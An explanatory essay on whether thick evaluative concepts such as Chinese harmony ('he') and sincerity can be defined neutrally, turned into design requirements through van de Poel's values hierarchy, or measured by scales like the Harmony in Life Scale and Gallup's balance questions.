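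His evidence comes from words that some people find objectionable. People who see nothing admirable in sexual restraint avoid saying "Isolde is chaste", but they also avoid saying "Isolde isn't chaste" or asking whether she is. If the praise were part of what "Isolde is chaste" asserts, they should be able to deny the sentence or ask about it without endorsing the praise. People can also cancel the evaluation that a word usually conveys. Someone can complain that a carnival wasn't lewd and hope it will be next year. A sociologist could similarly write, "Whether or not this is a good thing, the village is harmonious."

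Brent Kyle, who thinks the evaluation is part of the meaning, explains this differently. He points out that listeners often take "not happy" to mean unhappy. They may likewise take "not chaste" to mean unchaste, which people who dislike the word don't want to suggest. He adds that even asking whether Isolde is chaste suggests that she might be, whereas objectors think that nothing is chaste. Defenders of the usual view can also say that some reversals aren't literal. For example, Chinese internet users say that a post has "been harmonised" when censors have deleted it, but the joke depends on the word's usual favourable meaning.

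In *Separability and the Effect of Valence. An Empirical Study of Thick Concepts*, Willemsen and Reuter tested how ordinary speakers use words that both describe and evaluate. According to Väyrynen's survey of the debate, they found that people can't cancel the evaluation as freely as they can cancel an ordinary hint, such as when "I have to work" suggests that the speaker won't come to a party. People found it easier to cancel the praise in favourable words than the criticism in unfavourable ones. If that holds for "harmonious" and "sincere", outsiders may find these words easier to use neutrally than "cruel".

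Väyrynen also doubts that shapelessness has anything special to do with values. Perhaps nobody could say what all pains or all beliefs have in common without using psychological words, but few people would conclude that "pain" is an evaluation. If Väyrynen is right, the consultant still has no neutral rule for *he*, but her failure to find one doesn't show that approval is part of its meaning.

### Learning from examples

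The founder's daughter has sat in on perhaps 200 meetings. Nobody has ever given her a rule, yet she and her father nearly always agree about new meetings. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that this sort of learning would be impossible if the cases had no descriptive pattern. They are writing about moral words in general, such as "right", which people learn from a finite number of examples and then apply to new cases. If the examples had nothing in common that new cases might share, people could not learn from them how to apply the word.

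If the father and daughter each tossed a coin for each of ten new meetings to mark it as *he* or *tong*, they would agree on all ten only once in 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, attempts on average. If they regularly agree, they must both be responding to something.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith also stress how much moral judgements depend on descriptive information. In their example, people learn that somebody broke a promise and think the act wrong. They change their minds when they hear that breaking the promise saved a life, then return to their first opinion when they hear that many more lives were lost as a result.

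Particularists, who doubt that moral judgement depends on principles, can reply that the father and daughter are responding to an evaluative pattern. The daughter has learned to notice when people give an objection the weight it deserves, and her examples shared that even if they shared no neutral feature. A critic may answer that she has only words, faces and tones of voice to go on, so something in them must lead her to her verdict. Particularists can accept this for any single meeting but deny that the same feature always counts the same way. A raised voice may count towards harmony in one meeting because it shows that a junior employee feels safe, and against it in another because it frightens everyone.

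Jackson, Pettit and Smith also argue that shapelessness would violate the platitude that words apply to things because of how those things are. Tsu (2012) defends shapelessness against this charge in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*. The particularist does seem to have an answer, since the word *he* can apply to each meeting because of how that meeting is, without applying to all of them for the same reason.

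The daughter's brain takes in sights and sounds and produces verdicts. The learning argument therefore does establish at least one pattern, namely whatever leads people with her upbringing to say *he*. McDowell could probably accept this pattern, because the meetings are grouped together only by the responses of people who have the concept. He denied that the meetings must share a resemblance that someone without the concept could find.

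Even if Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, people may not be able to write the pattern down. Most people can recognise a friend's face in a crowd but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. The pattern in harmonious meetings could likewise be real and still take a million words to state. Software that learns from labelled examples, as language models do, might in principle pick up such a pattern without anyone stating it.

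### No definition, no rulebook, no way in

When the consultant reports that harmony can't be defined, the founder could take her to mean any of these:

- **No neutral definition exists.** No combination of neutral features belongs to all the *he* meetings and only to them. This is shapelessness.
- **Nobody can write one down.** There may be such a combination, but it is too long or subtle to state, or the language lacks words for it.
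- **Outsiders can't learn the concept.** However hard she tries, she will never sort new meetings as the founder does.

The first claim implies the second, because nobody can write down a definition that doesn't exist, but the second could be true even if the first is false. Neither implies the third, since she might learn the concept as the daughter did. The learning argument, if it works, refutes only the first claim. Even if all three claims are true, someone could still write a definition that uses other value words. For example, "People gave each objection the weight it deserved" is a good explanation of *he* for someone who can tell how much weight an objection deserves.

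McDowell had a separate argument for the second claim, which he applied to moral judgement generally. It comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who learns to add 2. The pupil gets everything right up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008 and insists he is carrying on in the same way. The teacher can explain further, but the pupil could misunderstand the explanation too. McDowell concluded that no formula by itself makes people go on in the same way, and that they rely on shared interests and a shared sense of what is similar. He thought anyone who reduced a virtue to rules would sooner or later meet a case where following the rules mechanically seemed wrong.

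Elstein and Hurka object that if this is true of courage, it is equally true of goodness, so it doesn't show whether thick concepts can be split into thin ones and descriptions. Another problem is that the example concerns arithmetic, which people have codified precisely enough for pocket calculators to do it. Väyrynen cites Gerald Lang's argument that Wittgenstein's points don't show evaluative words to be essentially impossible to codify. McDowell's prediction about rulebooks for virtues is plausible, but the history of contract law is better evidence for it than the example of the pupil.

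Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge deny the second claim. *Explaining Moral Knowledge* (2014) reports their view that a person of practical wisdom has absorbed a finite and manageable set of principles that together codify all of morality. The article replies that particularists may be able to explain quite easily how someone knows that a particular act is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes a cautious position, on which some moral principles may exist but are at best crutches that morally sensitive people wouldn't need and that might even lead them astray. The consultant isn't sensitive to harmony yet, so she may need a crutch, though she should expect it to fail in unusual meetings.

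### Williams's observer

Williams himself thought the third claim was false. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he describes a sympathetic observer, such as an anthropologist, who follows a community's use of a thick concept closely enough to predict it and even join discussions about it. The observer has to grasp the concept's point, which means using imagination to see what the insiders care about, but doesn't have to adopt the concept. For example, an atheist can learn to predict very well what a congregation will call blasphemous.

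Williams thought the observer's position affects what they can say. He imagines a school whose pupils call one building "Weeds", a name that only members of the school may use. A visitor can't properly say "Robertson is at Weeds", but can report that Smith said so and add that what Smith said is true. The consultant could likewise write "The founder would call this meeting *he*, and by his standards he would be right." If Väyrynen is right about how people convey approval, the consultant has more freedom than the visitor, because she can call the meeting *he* herself and add that she isn't praising it.

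The consultant's questions could change how employees think about their own practices. Williams imagined a "hypertraditional" society that uses thick concepts but never asks whether its practices are good. He argued that once its members start to ask, they may lose their old concepts and the knowledge they expressed with them. Väyrynen points out that people might instead keep the concept but stop approving of what it describes, or find a new use for the concept. The company is not hypertraditional, but employees who spend a month explaining to the consultant why silence can be harmonious may see silence differently afterwards.

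Her work depends on whether she can extend the concept of *he* to new cases without finding out what people value in it. McDowell, Williams, and Elstein and Hurka all think this is impossible or at least very unlikely to work, though they disagree about nearly everything else. Their agreement is a good reason for her to spend less time counting objections and more time asking the founder why he labelled the silent meeting *he*. It matters little to her whether there is a neutral pattern that nobody can state. She also doesn't need to know whether approval is part of the meaning of *he* or something people convey by using it, although she should expect managers to take the label as praise and its absence as criticism.

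The consultant can also test whether she has understood the founder. Suppose she marks 20 new transcripts before seeing anyone else's answers. If the founder and his daughter agree with each other on 18, and the consultant agrees with each of them on 17, she is applying the concept about as well as an insider. If she agrees with each of them on only 11, she is doing little better than chance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rosalind Hursthouse claims that even toddlers can know what it takes to follow the rule "Be kind to your brother", so a diligent adult should be able to get a high score.

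A high score would show that she can predict what the founder calls *he*. Elstein and Hurka distinguish what a speaker means a thick word to cover, which depends on what the speaker thinks is good, from what it really covers, which depends on what is good. The founder may have marked a meeting *he* because the junior staff gave way gracefully, while the junior staff complained afterwards that nobody had listened to them. The consultant could predict both verdicts without knowing which was right.

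## How is harmony or sincerity turned into design requirements?

Once the consultant can mark meetings as the founder does, she can tell him which ones were harmonious, but she still has to decide what the software should do. It could show the manager who hasn't spoken yet, or block a decision until someone has answered every objection. Engineers call these design requirements, which are properties a product must have, stated clearly enough to check. In 2013 the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed a method for turning a value into requirements, and several other writers have suggested what harmony and sincerity should mean for technology.

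### Values, norms and requirements

Van de Poel uses a values hierarchy with three levels. Values, such as animal welfare, are at the top. Norms are in the middle and state what people should do or aim for if they take the value seriously. Design requirements are at the bottom.

His main example is housing for laying hens. The designers of battery cages originally wanted cheap eggs, so they looked at how many eggs each hen laid and how much feed she ate. When the public began to worry about the hens' welfare, scientists who study animal behaviour worked out what hens need to do. Their findings suggested several norms: a hen should have enough living space, a nest to lay in, somewhere to scratch and bathe in dust, and a perch. Regulators then turned the norm about space into numbers. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements*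 (2018) gives them as at least 450 square centimetres of floor for each hen (less than three quarters of a sheet of A4 paper), with a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65 per cent of the area.

Van de Poel calls the move down the hierarchy "specification". Regulators must use judgement, because nobody can deduce 450 square centimetres from the idea of animal welfare, or even from the norm of enough living space. They can also change their minds. A 1999 European directive required 750 square centimetres for each hen in cages with nests and perches.

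Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, distinguishes specifying a value from conceptualising it, which means clarifying what the value is in general. His example is privacy in a health app. If privacy is secrecy, the app should collect as little personal data as possible and delete it after a time. If privacy is control, users need a way to decide who sees their data and to change their minds later. If privacy means that information goes only where people find it fitting, such as to a doctor but not to an employer, the designers have to find out what people expect before they build anything.

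The Delft institute's article proposes adding a level for conceptions, which the hierarchy lacks, between values and norms. For hens, this would mean deciding whether welfare consists in meeting natural needs or in how the birds feel, which designers might try to measure through stress. Van de Poel grants that philosophers could question natural behaviour as a standard. Even if people in a state of nature felt a need to kill, nobody would count killing as part of human welfare.

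The extra level matters even more for harmony. A designer working from Japanese *wa* might build a tool that collects objections privately before a meeting, while one working from Yan Ying's idea of *he* would want people to raise objections in front of the person in charge.

We can also read the hierarchy upwards by asking what each requirement is for the sake of. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) lists four relations that van de Poel counts as "for the sake of". The lower element may be a means to the higher one, a goal that contributes to it, something that enables it without contributing directly, or something that removes an obstacle to it. At the furniture company in Shandong, asking everyone for objections could be a means to harmony, and teaching junior staff to object well could be a goal that contributes to it. Translating the slides for a foreign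 colleague would only enable harmony, and muting a manager who shouts would remove an obstacle to it.

Design requirements serve values, not the reverse. Regulators require nests, for example, to protect the welfare of hens. A value also doesn't automatically justify every requirement that people derive from it. Even if the welfare of hens matters a great deal, 450 square centimetres of space per hen may be too little.

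### When a specification is good enough

Van de Poel divides specification into two steps. The first turns a value into norms, moving from what is good to what people ought to do. Each norm has to be an appropriate response to the value, and the norms together have to be a sufficient response. Giving hens plenty of space but no nest, for example, would be appropriate but insufficient. The second step makes the norms more specific about when they apply, what they aim at and what people have to do. In a talk also titled *Design for values*, van de Poel checks the result by asking whether meeting the requirements counts as respecting the value.

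The cage may not pass this demanding test. At the lecture described in the Delft institute's article, someone asked whether designers who cared about animal welfare should design battery cages at all. Van de Poel agreed that the question was morally important but said his approach doesn't cover it, because it starts after people have decided what to design. A regulator could therefore choose the best possible cage size and still not respect the hens' welfare.

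The idea of specification owes much to the American philosopher Henry Richardson's *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems* (1990). Richardson wanted an alternative to the familiar ways of applying general principles, either by deducing the answer from a principle, which fails when two principles conflict, or by weighing the principles against each other in each case. Furlan, in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, quotes Richardson's complaint that intuitive weighing suffers from "arbitrariness and lack of rational grounding".

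Richardson instead proposes rewriting a norm by adding clauses about who should do what, when, how or to whom. Suppose a hospital tells its doctors to be truthful with patients and not to harm them. The two norms conflict when a frightened patient asks not to hear her test results. The hospital could specify the first norm as "Tell patients the truth about their condition when they want to know it."

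For Richardson, a narrower norm specifies a broader one only if acting on the narrower norm is a way of acting on the broader one, and the added clauses are relevant to the broader norm. "Tell patients the truth on Tuesdays" fails this test because the day has nothing to do with the point of telling the truth. Richardson also held that a specification is justified if, on reflection, it makes people's norms fit together and support each other better.

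That last condition can leave a choice. The hospital could also remove the conflict by specifying the second norm, so that distress at true news no longer counts as harm. Both changes make the norms consistent, and doctors who disagree about which is better must still use judgement. But they can now argue about two written proposals, which is better than arguing from two conflicting intuitions. Furlan reports that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who wrote an influential textbook of medical ethics, adopted specification in later editions and kept weighing for the conflicts that remained. *Specifying Specification* (Paulo, 2016) discusses Richardson's method as a way to keep the link between an ethical theory and its applications stable.

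Even after specifying a value well, designers may still have to measure something. Peter Kroes and van de Poel compare this with measuring temperature. A mercury thermometer gives a poor reading for a single drop of water because the drop contains too little heat to warm the mercury. Physicists can tell that the reading is wrong because they have a well-tested theory of heat and other ways to measure temperature. Kroes and van de Poel argue that moral values have no such network of theories and procedures.

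Engineers can measure how flammable and how toxic a refrigerant is, and other laboratories can repeat the tests. But someone has to decide whether safety consists of these two properties and how much each should count. Kroes and van de Poel call these decisions second-order value judgements, and think they undermine any claim to measure a value objectively. They don't conclude that the measurements are arbitrary. Engineers have agreed on technical codes and standards, including ones for refrigerants, that can support a reasonable consensus, whereas the consultant has no comparable code for harmonious meetings.

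### Harmony, ritual and tact

In 2012 the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong brought Confucian harmony into the ethics of technology, starting from Kam-por Yu's four features of harmony. He drew three conditions for a harmonious relation from the classical comparisons with cooking, music and health. The parties must perform their own roles, relate to each other appropriately, and not dominate one another.

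The first and third conditions can lead to requirements fairly quickly. For example, the designers of a video-meeting tool could give each participant the documents needed for their part, and warn anyone who has talked for more than 40 per cent of the time. The second condition hardly helps, because "appropriately" leaves most of the designers' questions unanswered. Wong thinks some vagueness is justified, since harmonising is a skill that people keep practising and he isn't looking for final answers. This fits the Confucian texts well, but designers need a provisional answer before they release the tool.

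In *Why Confucianism Matters in Ethics of Technology*, Pak-Hang Wong later used ritual (*li*), which in Confucian texts covers everyday manners as well as ceremonies, to clarify what "appropriately" means. He proposes that designers use a community's existing manners both to judge technology and to guide its design. For instance, a care robot that comes only when called would suit a community where people ask for help when they need it, but would neglect people in a community where they expect someone to notice.

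Of the proposals for harmony, this one probably comes closest to a checkable requirement. Designers can observe how people in a care home offer help, build similar gestures into the robot and test whether residents recognise them. They might require that nine out of ten residents do. The weakness is that the standard is local manners, even when those are bad. If nurses on a ward usually talk over the patients' heads, a robot that did the same would meet the standard. Wong acknowledges that he hasn't explained why ritual should have authority, especially for non-Confucians, or how it can change. He admits that without an account of change his approach would be conservative.

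It is also hard to reconcile with sincerity. Wong accepts robotic care without mental states behind it, as long as the robot's expressions fit the community's manners and the people it looks after see them as care. Yet he also cites Confucius's remark that people feed even their dogs and horses, so feeding one's parents without respect is no different (*Analects* 2.7). A robot with no attitudes cannot show real respect, even if its manners are correct.

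Nicolas Berberich, Toyoaki Nishida and Shoko Suzuki proposed in 2020 that harmony be added to five widely used principles of AI ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice and explicability. They connect harmony with the German word *Takt*, which means both a musical beat and tact. A tactful person senses what a situation calls for and often holds back. So they want designers to ask which tasks a system shouldn't perform, when it should stay silent, and what information it shouldn't collect.

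Their examples come close to requirements. A camera system that checks whether people are keeping their distance in an epidemic should detect faces without recognising them, or nobody should build it. A woman who has had a miscarriage shouldn't keep seeing advertisements for baby products, and if the system can't know what happened, she should at least have a way to stop them. An auditor could check whether the camera system recognises faces and whether the woman can stop the advertisements. Like Summers's list of kinds of bad faith, these requirements mainly rule things out.

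Requiring a system to create harmony would be much harder. Berberich and his colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot tried to calm a team by responding to personal attacks, but made the participants more aware of the conflict. They don't want engineers to build machines that maximise harmony. They doubt that machines can sense harmony beyond simple signs such as people moving in time with each other, and think the people involved should judge it together.

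### Sincerity as good manners

In *Emotional AI, Ethics, and Japanese Spice*, McStay (2021) discusses technology that infers people's feelings from their faces, voices and gestures. He draws four contributions, which he calls spices, from modern Japanese philosophy and the traditions behind it.

The first is community. McStay argues that privacy belongs to groups as well as individuals, so a system that reads the mood of a crowd raises ethical questions even if it identifies nobody. Towns should have room to make their own agreements about such systems. The second is wholeness, or respect for the context from which a system takes its data. A designer could apply this by adding a line to every report, such as "Based on four seconds of video without sound." The fourth is heart, which calls for sensitivity to the relationships people form with machines. Some Japanese owners, for example, have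 held religious rites for their robot dogs. Heart is the hardest of the four to turn into something an auditor could check.

The third contribution, sincere conduct, is much more definite. McStay quotes a saying he attributes to Confucius, that in ritual one doesn't exceed the proper measure, take liberties with others or presume intimacy with them. Suppose a department store installs cameras that estimate how its customers feel. Its designers might specify the saying as follows:

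- **Proper measure:** the system stores hourly totals and deletes every image within a second.
- **No liberties:** the store never changes a price or an offer because of a customer's mood.
- **No presumed intimacy:** neither staff nor screens mention a customer's feelings unless the customer has brought them up.

An inspector could check all three requirements from the store's records and a few visits, and they protect customers from things that many would resent. But the saying is about ritual, and it describes something closer to decorum than to most conceptions of sincerity that philosophers have defended. The store could meet all three requirements and still lie to customers with a sign saying "We do not analyse your face." McStay connects sincere conduct with openness about one's intentions, so the designers should add a requirement that the sign describe what the cameras do.

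### Two housemates and one living room

The case of the two roommates who both want the living room from eight to ten every evening is small enough to specify in full. In this example, Ruth is the researcher, Tess is the one who watches television, and a housing association wants a booking app that will promote harmony in its shared homes. The app's designers start from Li's and Yu's accounts of harmony and write four norms, with a requirement for each, keeping Wong's three conditions in mind. They then test the three arrangements that the Notre Dame reviewer compared.

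| Norm | Requirement | Both watch television | Tess is shut out | Three each and a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each can use the room for what she wants to do | At least 3 evenings a week each | Fails: Ruth has 0 | Fails: Tess has 0 | Passes |
| They give each other reasons | A written reason within 24 hours of refusing a request | Passes: nobody asks | Fails | Passes |
| Neither decides alone | Both confirm the timetable before it starts | Passes | Fails | Passes |
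| They keep adjusting | A review on a fixed date within 8 weeks | Fails: no date | Fails | Passes |

The requirements lead to the same result the Notre Dame reviewer reached by applying Li's account directly. The coin-toss arrangement passes only because the designers have added a review date and a rule about reasons, which the reviewer's roommates didn't have. Watching television together passes the second requirement only because Ruth never asks for anything, which Yan Ying would recognise as sameness.

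The minimum of three comes partly from arithmetic. If each housemate must have at least *m* evenings out of seven, 2*m* can't be more than 7, so 3 is the largest whole number that works. But this assumes that both should have the same minimum. If Ruth had a thesis due and Tess only wanted something on in the background, someone could reasonably argue for five evenings for Ruth and two for Tess. The designers had even less basis for deducing the 24 hours and the 8 weeks.

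A minimum also misses some differences. Over the eight weeks before the review, there is about a 7 per cent chance that one housemate will win at least seven of the eight coin tosses, which would give her 31 evenings or more and the other 25 or fewer. Taking turns on Sundays would give them exactly 28 each. Both methods meet the minimum, although tossing a coin guarantees only equal chances, not equal shares.

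Small changes of wording matter too. If Ruth and Tess share the room every night and Tess wears headphones, the arrangement meets the first requirement as written, but it would have failed if the designers had written "has the room to herself". They could catch that mistake by asking why Ruth would need the room to herself. She needs quiet, which the headphones would provide.

*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a method for bringing such requirements closer to code. It breaks normative goals down into tasks with formal specifications, preconditions and triggering events. One example concerns consent to check someone's vital signs. The rule about reasons fits this format well. The trigger is a refusal, the task is to collect a reason and pass it on, and the deadline is 24 hours. The app can easily check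 that Tess typed something in time, but if she typed "Because I don't feel like it", someone still has to decide whether that is the kind of reason the rule was meant to get.

### A timetable that rests on fear

Now suppose Tess holds the lease and Ruth is her lodger. In October, during an argument about the washing-up, Tess said she could make Ruth move out by Friday. Neither has mentioned it since. Tess proposes three evenings each and a coin toss for Sunday, and Ruth confirms within a minute. Ruth would have liked Tuesdays, because she teaches on Wednesday mornings, but she doesn't ask. On Sundays Tess tosses the coin in her bedroom and announces the result. After eight weeks they hold the review, and both tick "No changes".

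The app records a pass on every requirement, but few people would call this harmony. Ruth isn't living well, and she goes along with Tess because she is afraid. The specification is inadequate by van de Poel's test, because meeting the requirements doesn't count as respecting the value.

The mistake lies partly in the third requirement. The designers wanted to ensure that neither housemate decided alone, but the app records only that Ruth confirmed the timetable, not whether she could safely have refused. Tess dominates Ruth through what she could do, and nothing appears in the log as long as she doesn't need to do it. Van de Poel similarly warns that compromises between stakeholders may reflect the views of the powerful and be morally unacceptable even though people accept them.

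The norms were also insufficient, because none required that each housemate be able to disagree without risking her home. The designers could add this norm and require either a lease in both names or three months' notice for a lodger. Both would be easy to check, and each would remove much of Tess's power. The designers could also ask someone from the housing association to talk to each housemate alone before the review. An anonymous survey would be useless in a house of two, since Tess would know who had complained. Counting refusals wouldn't help either, because two good friends might go eight weeks without refusing each other anything.

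These changes would help a lodger who fears eviction, but not one who fears Tess's temper. Furlan defends the view that no finite list can include all the exceptions to moral principles. If he is right, the designers can't expect to complete the requirements by adding one for each new case. The story of Ruth and Tess doesn't prove this, since a fifth or sixth requirement might have been enough. But the designers couldn't tell from the log that they had finished.

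The requirements can also be too strict. If Ruth and Tess are friends, Tess might go to her sister's for a week so that Ruth can finish her thesis. It may be their most harmonious week of the year, but the app would record a failure because Tess had none of her guaranteed evenings. The designers could let a housemate waive her minimum, but then the frightened Ruth would waive hers whenever Tess hinted, and she would write "Happy to!" just as a friend would. The app would have to know whether she meant it to tell a willing waiver from a frightened one. If the designers allowed only one waived week in every eight, a frightened lodger could give away at most three of her 24 guaranteed evenings.

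## Do scales and indices of harmony and sincerity measure what they name?

The booking app doesn't show whether Ruth means "Happy to!", so the housing association might try asking the housemates directly. Psychologists already have a questionnaire for this, the Harmony in Life Scale. People rate five statements, including "I am in harmony" and "I fit well with my surroundings", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Suppose Tess scores 33 out of 35 and Ruth scores 28. The association concludes that the house is harmonious, even though Ruth has stopped hoping for Tuesdays and has got used to living carefully.

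That depends on the scale's construct validity, or how well it measures harmony. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out this idea in 1955 for qualities that no agreed procedure defines. Nobody can compare Ruth's score of 28 with her true level of harmony, so researchers collect indirect evidence. They check whether the statements cover the concept and whether people's answers to them rise and fall together. They also check whether the scores correlate with things that should accompany harmony, and whether the scores differ enough from those for something else, such as contentment, to justify a separate name.

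Reliability is easier to establish. A reliable scale gives consistent results, but it may consistently measure the wrong thing.

### From 29 statements to five

*Validation of Subjective Well-Being Measures Using Item Response Theory* (Al Nima, Cloninger and colleagues, 2020) describes how Oscar Kjell and his colleagues built the Harmony in Life Scale. Kjell's team read the literature and wrote 29 statements about harmony, being attuned, fitting in, acceptance, adaptation, adjustment and peace of mind. They kept 15 after five psychologists rated the statements for relevance. The team gave these to 476 people and used factor analysis, a technique for finding a few underlying quantities that could explain why answers go together. A single factor explained 62.64 per cent of the variation. The team removed statements that repeated each other and kept five that were strongly related to the factor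 and suited their theory.

This procedure can only choose among statements that somebody has written. None of the themes on the team's list concerns disagreement, so a statement like "I tell my manager when I think he is wrong" could not have been selected, though Yan Ying would have thought it essential. The scale measures how settled people feel in their own lives. That is one reasonable meaning of "harmony" in English, but it leaves out most of *he*.

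The scores are fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.77 between two occasions. They also correlate at 0.76 with the Satisfaction with Life Scale, so the two scales share about 58 per cent of their variation (0.76 squared). Kjell's team still found that treating harmony and satisfaction as two factors fitted the answers better than treating them as one. When asked how they pursue harmony, people mention peace, balance, agreement and cooperation, whereas for satisfaction they mention jobs, money and achievement. The two concepts seem to be different, but a person's score on one scale is a good guide to their score on the other.

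Al Nima and colleagues gave the scale to about 500 people to test how well it works at different levels of harmony. Its scores were least reliable for people at either extreme. This matters little to a researcher comparing averages, but a housing association using the scale to find its unhappiest lodgers would be relying on the least reliable scores.

### When equal scores mean different things

Comparing groups requires measurement invariance, which means that people with the same amount of harmony give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to. Researchers usually assume that a person's expected answer to each statement follows a simple equation:

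> expected answer = *a* + *b* × harmony

Here *b* is how much the answer changes with harmony, and *a* is the answer expected from someone at the zero point of harmony, usually the average. The researchers test three increasingly strict conditions. Configural invariance requires the same statements to cluster together in both groups. Metric invariance also requires each statement to have the same *b* in both groups, and scalar invariance requires the same *a* as well.

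Suppose people in one village think it polite to say they accept their lot, so their intercept *a* for the statement about acceptance is 6, while in the next village it is 5. The first village will score a point higher on that statement even if the two are equally harmonious. Scalar invariance requires *a* to be the same in both villages, so researchers want it before they compare averages.

*Harmony in Life Scale* (Satici and Gocet Tekin, 2017) reports how 253 university students answered a Turkish translation of the scale. A single factor fitted all the students' answers well. But when the researchers required men and women to have the same *a* for each statement, an index of fit on which 1 is perfect fell from 0.91 to 0.74. Researchers usually worry about a fall of more than 0.01. Satici and Gocet Tekin concluded that the Turkish scale isn't suitable for comparing men with women. Since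 it can't compare these groups even when they share a language and a classroom, we can't assume that it can compare countries.

The scale did better than this in some African samples and worse in others. Cromhout, Schutte and colleagues (2023) point out in *Psychometric properties of the Harmony in Life Scale* that 406 of the original 476 respondents were American. They tested the scale on four more samples. Two groups of South Africans (287 and 427 people) and one group of Ghanaians (420) answered in English, and 400 South Africans answered in Setswana.

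The two English-speaking South African groups met all three conditions. When the researchers added the Ghanaians, they had to let the groups differ on two statements, about accepting one's conditions and fitting in with one's surroundings. A frightened lodger might agree with these same two statements because she has learned not to ask for anything.

The single-factor model fitted the Setswana version badly. Setswana has no separate word for "harmony", so the translators used *kagiso*, which means peace and can refer to getting on with one's neighbours. Cromhout and colleagues suggest that the translation may measure a related but different concept. They also suggest that the scale itself may be the problem, because harmony in many African settings is about social relationships (they cite Metz) and none of the five statements mentions another person.

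Age or unfamiliarity with questionnaires might also explain some of the poor fit. The Setswana speakers were about 62 years old on average, and about 70 per cent of them had no more than seven years of schooling, while the English-speaking groups were much younger and better educated.

The Setswana scale's reliability coefficient was still 0.87, close to the 0.90 for English-speaking South Africans, so anyone who checked only reliability would have missed the problem. They might have concluded that Setswana speakers were the most harmonious group, because their average answer to "I am in harmony" was 6.03, against 4.73 in the first English-speaking group. Part of that gap may exist only because people find it easier to say they are at peace with their neighbours than to say they are in harmony.

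### Balance in a yes or no

In 2020 the polling company Gallup, working with a Japanese foundation, added several questions about balance and calm to its World Poll. The questions were meant to reflect non-Western ideas of well-being. The World Happiness Report's *Insights from the First Global Survey of Balance and Harmony* gives the results.

| Question | Highest share saying yes | Lowest share saying yes | Correlation with GDP per person |
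|---|---|---|---|
| Are the various aspects of your life in balance? | Finland and Malta, 90.4% | Zimbabwe, 20.2% | 0.69 |
| Do you feel at peace with your life? | Netherlands, 97.6% | Lebanon, 46.9% | 0.48 |
| Did you feel calm during a lot of yesterday? | Vietnam, 94.7% | Nepal, 37.7% | 0.25 |

The ten countries with the most balanced lives were all European. China came 13th with 85.3 per cent, Japan 73rd with 69.2 and South Korea 89th with 60.6. The gap between China and South Korea is more than twice the gap between the East Asian average (71.2) and the average for a group of rich Western countries (81.0), so "the East" is not a very useful category here.

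These figures don't show that Finland is more harmonious than Japan, because Gallup asked about balance and didn't use the word "harmony" in any of its questions. The World Happiness Report explains the difference using a team at work. A balanced team has a good mix of people and skills, but its members may not get on, while calling a team harmonious suggests that they do. The balance question also concerns the parts of one person's life, so a man who has stopped speaking to his brother, and has more time for his job, children and garden as a result, could truthfully say that his life is in balance.

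A yes-or-no answer loses information too. In one town, ten people might each rate the balance of their lives at 6 out of 10. In another, five people might rate it at 9 and five at 4. If people answer yes when their rating is 5 or higher, the first town scores 100 per cent and the second scores 50, although the second has the higher average rating.

People may also answer by different standards. The World Happiness Report raises the possibility that East Asians judge their lives by a higher standard, and some of its evidence could fit. With other factors held constant, people who called their lives balanced rated them 0.58 points higher on a ladder from 0 to 10 in East Asia, but only 0.29 points higher in the Western countries. If East Asians say yes only when their lives are very well balanced, the difference in ratings between those who say yes and those who say no should be larger there.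 But the pattern for feeling at peace is the opposite, with a difference of 0.28 points in East Asia and 0.73 in the West. A generally higher standard in East Asia can't easily explain both results.

Researchers can't test a single question for invariance the way they test a scale, because there are no other answers to compare it with. They could use anchoring vignettes, in which respondents rate the same fictional people as well as themselves. Gallup might describe a nurse who works 50 hours a week and sees her children on Sundays, and ask whether her life is in balance. If 70 per cent of Finns and 30 per cent of Japanese said yes, much of the gap between the two countries' ratings of their own lives would probably come from different standards.

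A Gallup question about whether people should focus more on taking care of themselves or of others has a similar problem. It is about what people should do more of, so a Korean woman who has spent ten years looking after her parents-in-law might well say that people should take better care of themselves. Answers like hers could help explain why only 25.4 per cent of East Asians chose others, against 44.6 per cent in the Western group, even if East Asians care more about social harmony.

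### Harmony between two people

The most serious gap in both the scale and the poll is that they rely on one person's answers about one life. Li-Li Huang, a psychologist at National Taiwan University, studies relationships instead. In *Interpersonal Harmony and Conflict for Chinese People*, Huang (2016) distinguishes genuine harmony, in which both people feel they cooperate and get on, from superficial harmony, in which they keep up appearances but privately feel at odds. On this account, Ruth and Tess have at best superficial harmony, which Huang treats as hidden conflict.

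Huang interviewed 30 adults and divided genuine and superficial harmony into three types each. People in genuine harmony may be at ease with each other (rapport), put each other's needs first (affiliation) or carry out their roles with tact (role-fitting). People in superficial harmony may limit their dealings to the business at hand (segmentation), keep up only polite formalities (alienation) or hold back their anger (inhibition).

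To test the six types, Huang gave questionnaires to about 500 adults in northern Taiwan. Each respondent read scenarios illustrating three of the types and matched each with one of six behaviours. If the types are distinct, most people should choose the behaviour that belongs to the scenario.

| Type of harmony in the scenario | Chose the expected behaviour | Chose the most popular alternative |
|---|---|---|
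| Rapport | 81.3% | 9.3% |
| Affiliation | 44.4% | 36.1% |
| Role-fitting | 44.7% | 28.2% |
| Segmentation | 34.6% | 29.9% |
| Alienation | 33.2% | 25.3% |
| Inhibition | 21.0% | 19.8% |

Huang takes these results as support for all six types, since the expected behaviour was always the most common choice. They strongly support rapport and give some support to the next four. For inhibition, 17 of the 81 people chose the expected behaviour and 16 chose the main alternative. If all 81 had picked at random, 13 or 14 would have chosen each answer on average, so 17 could easily be luck. This is unfortunate, because inhibition is the type that describes Ruth and the one Huang considers most likely to break out into open conflict.

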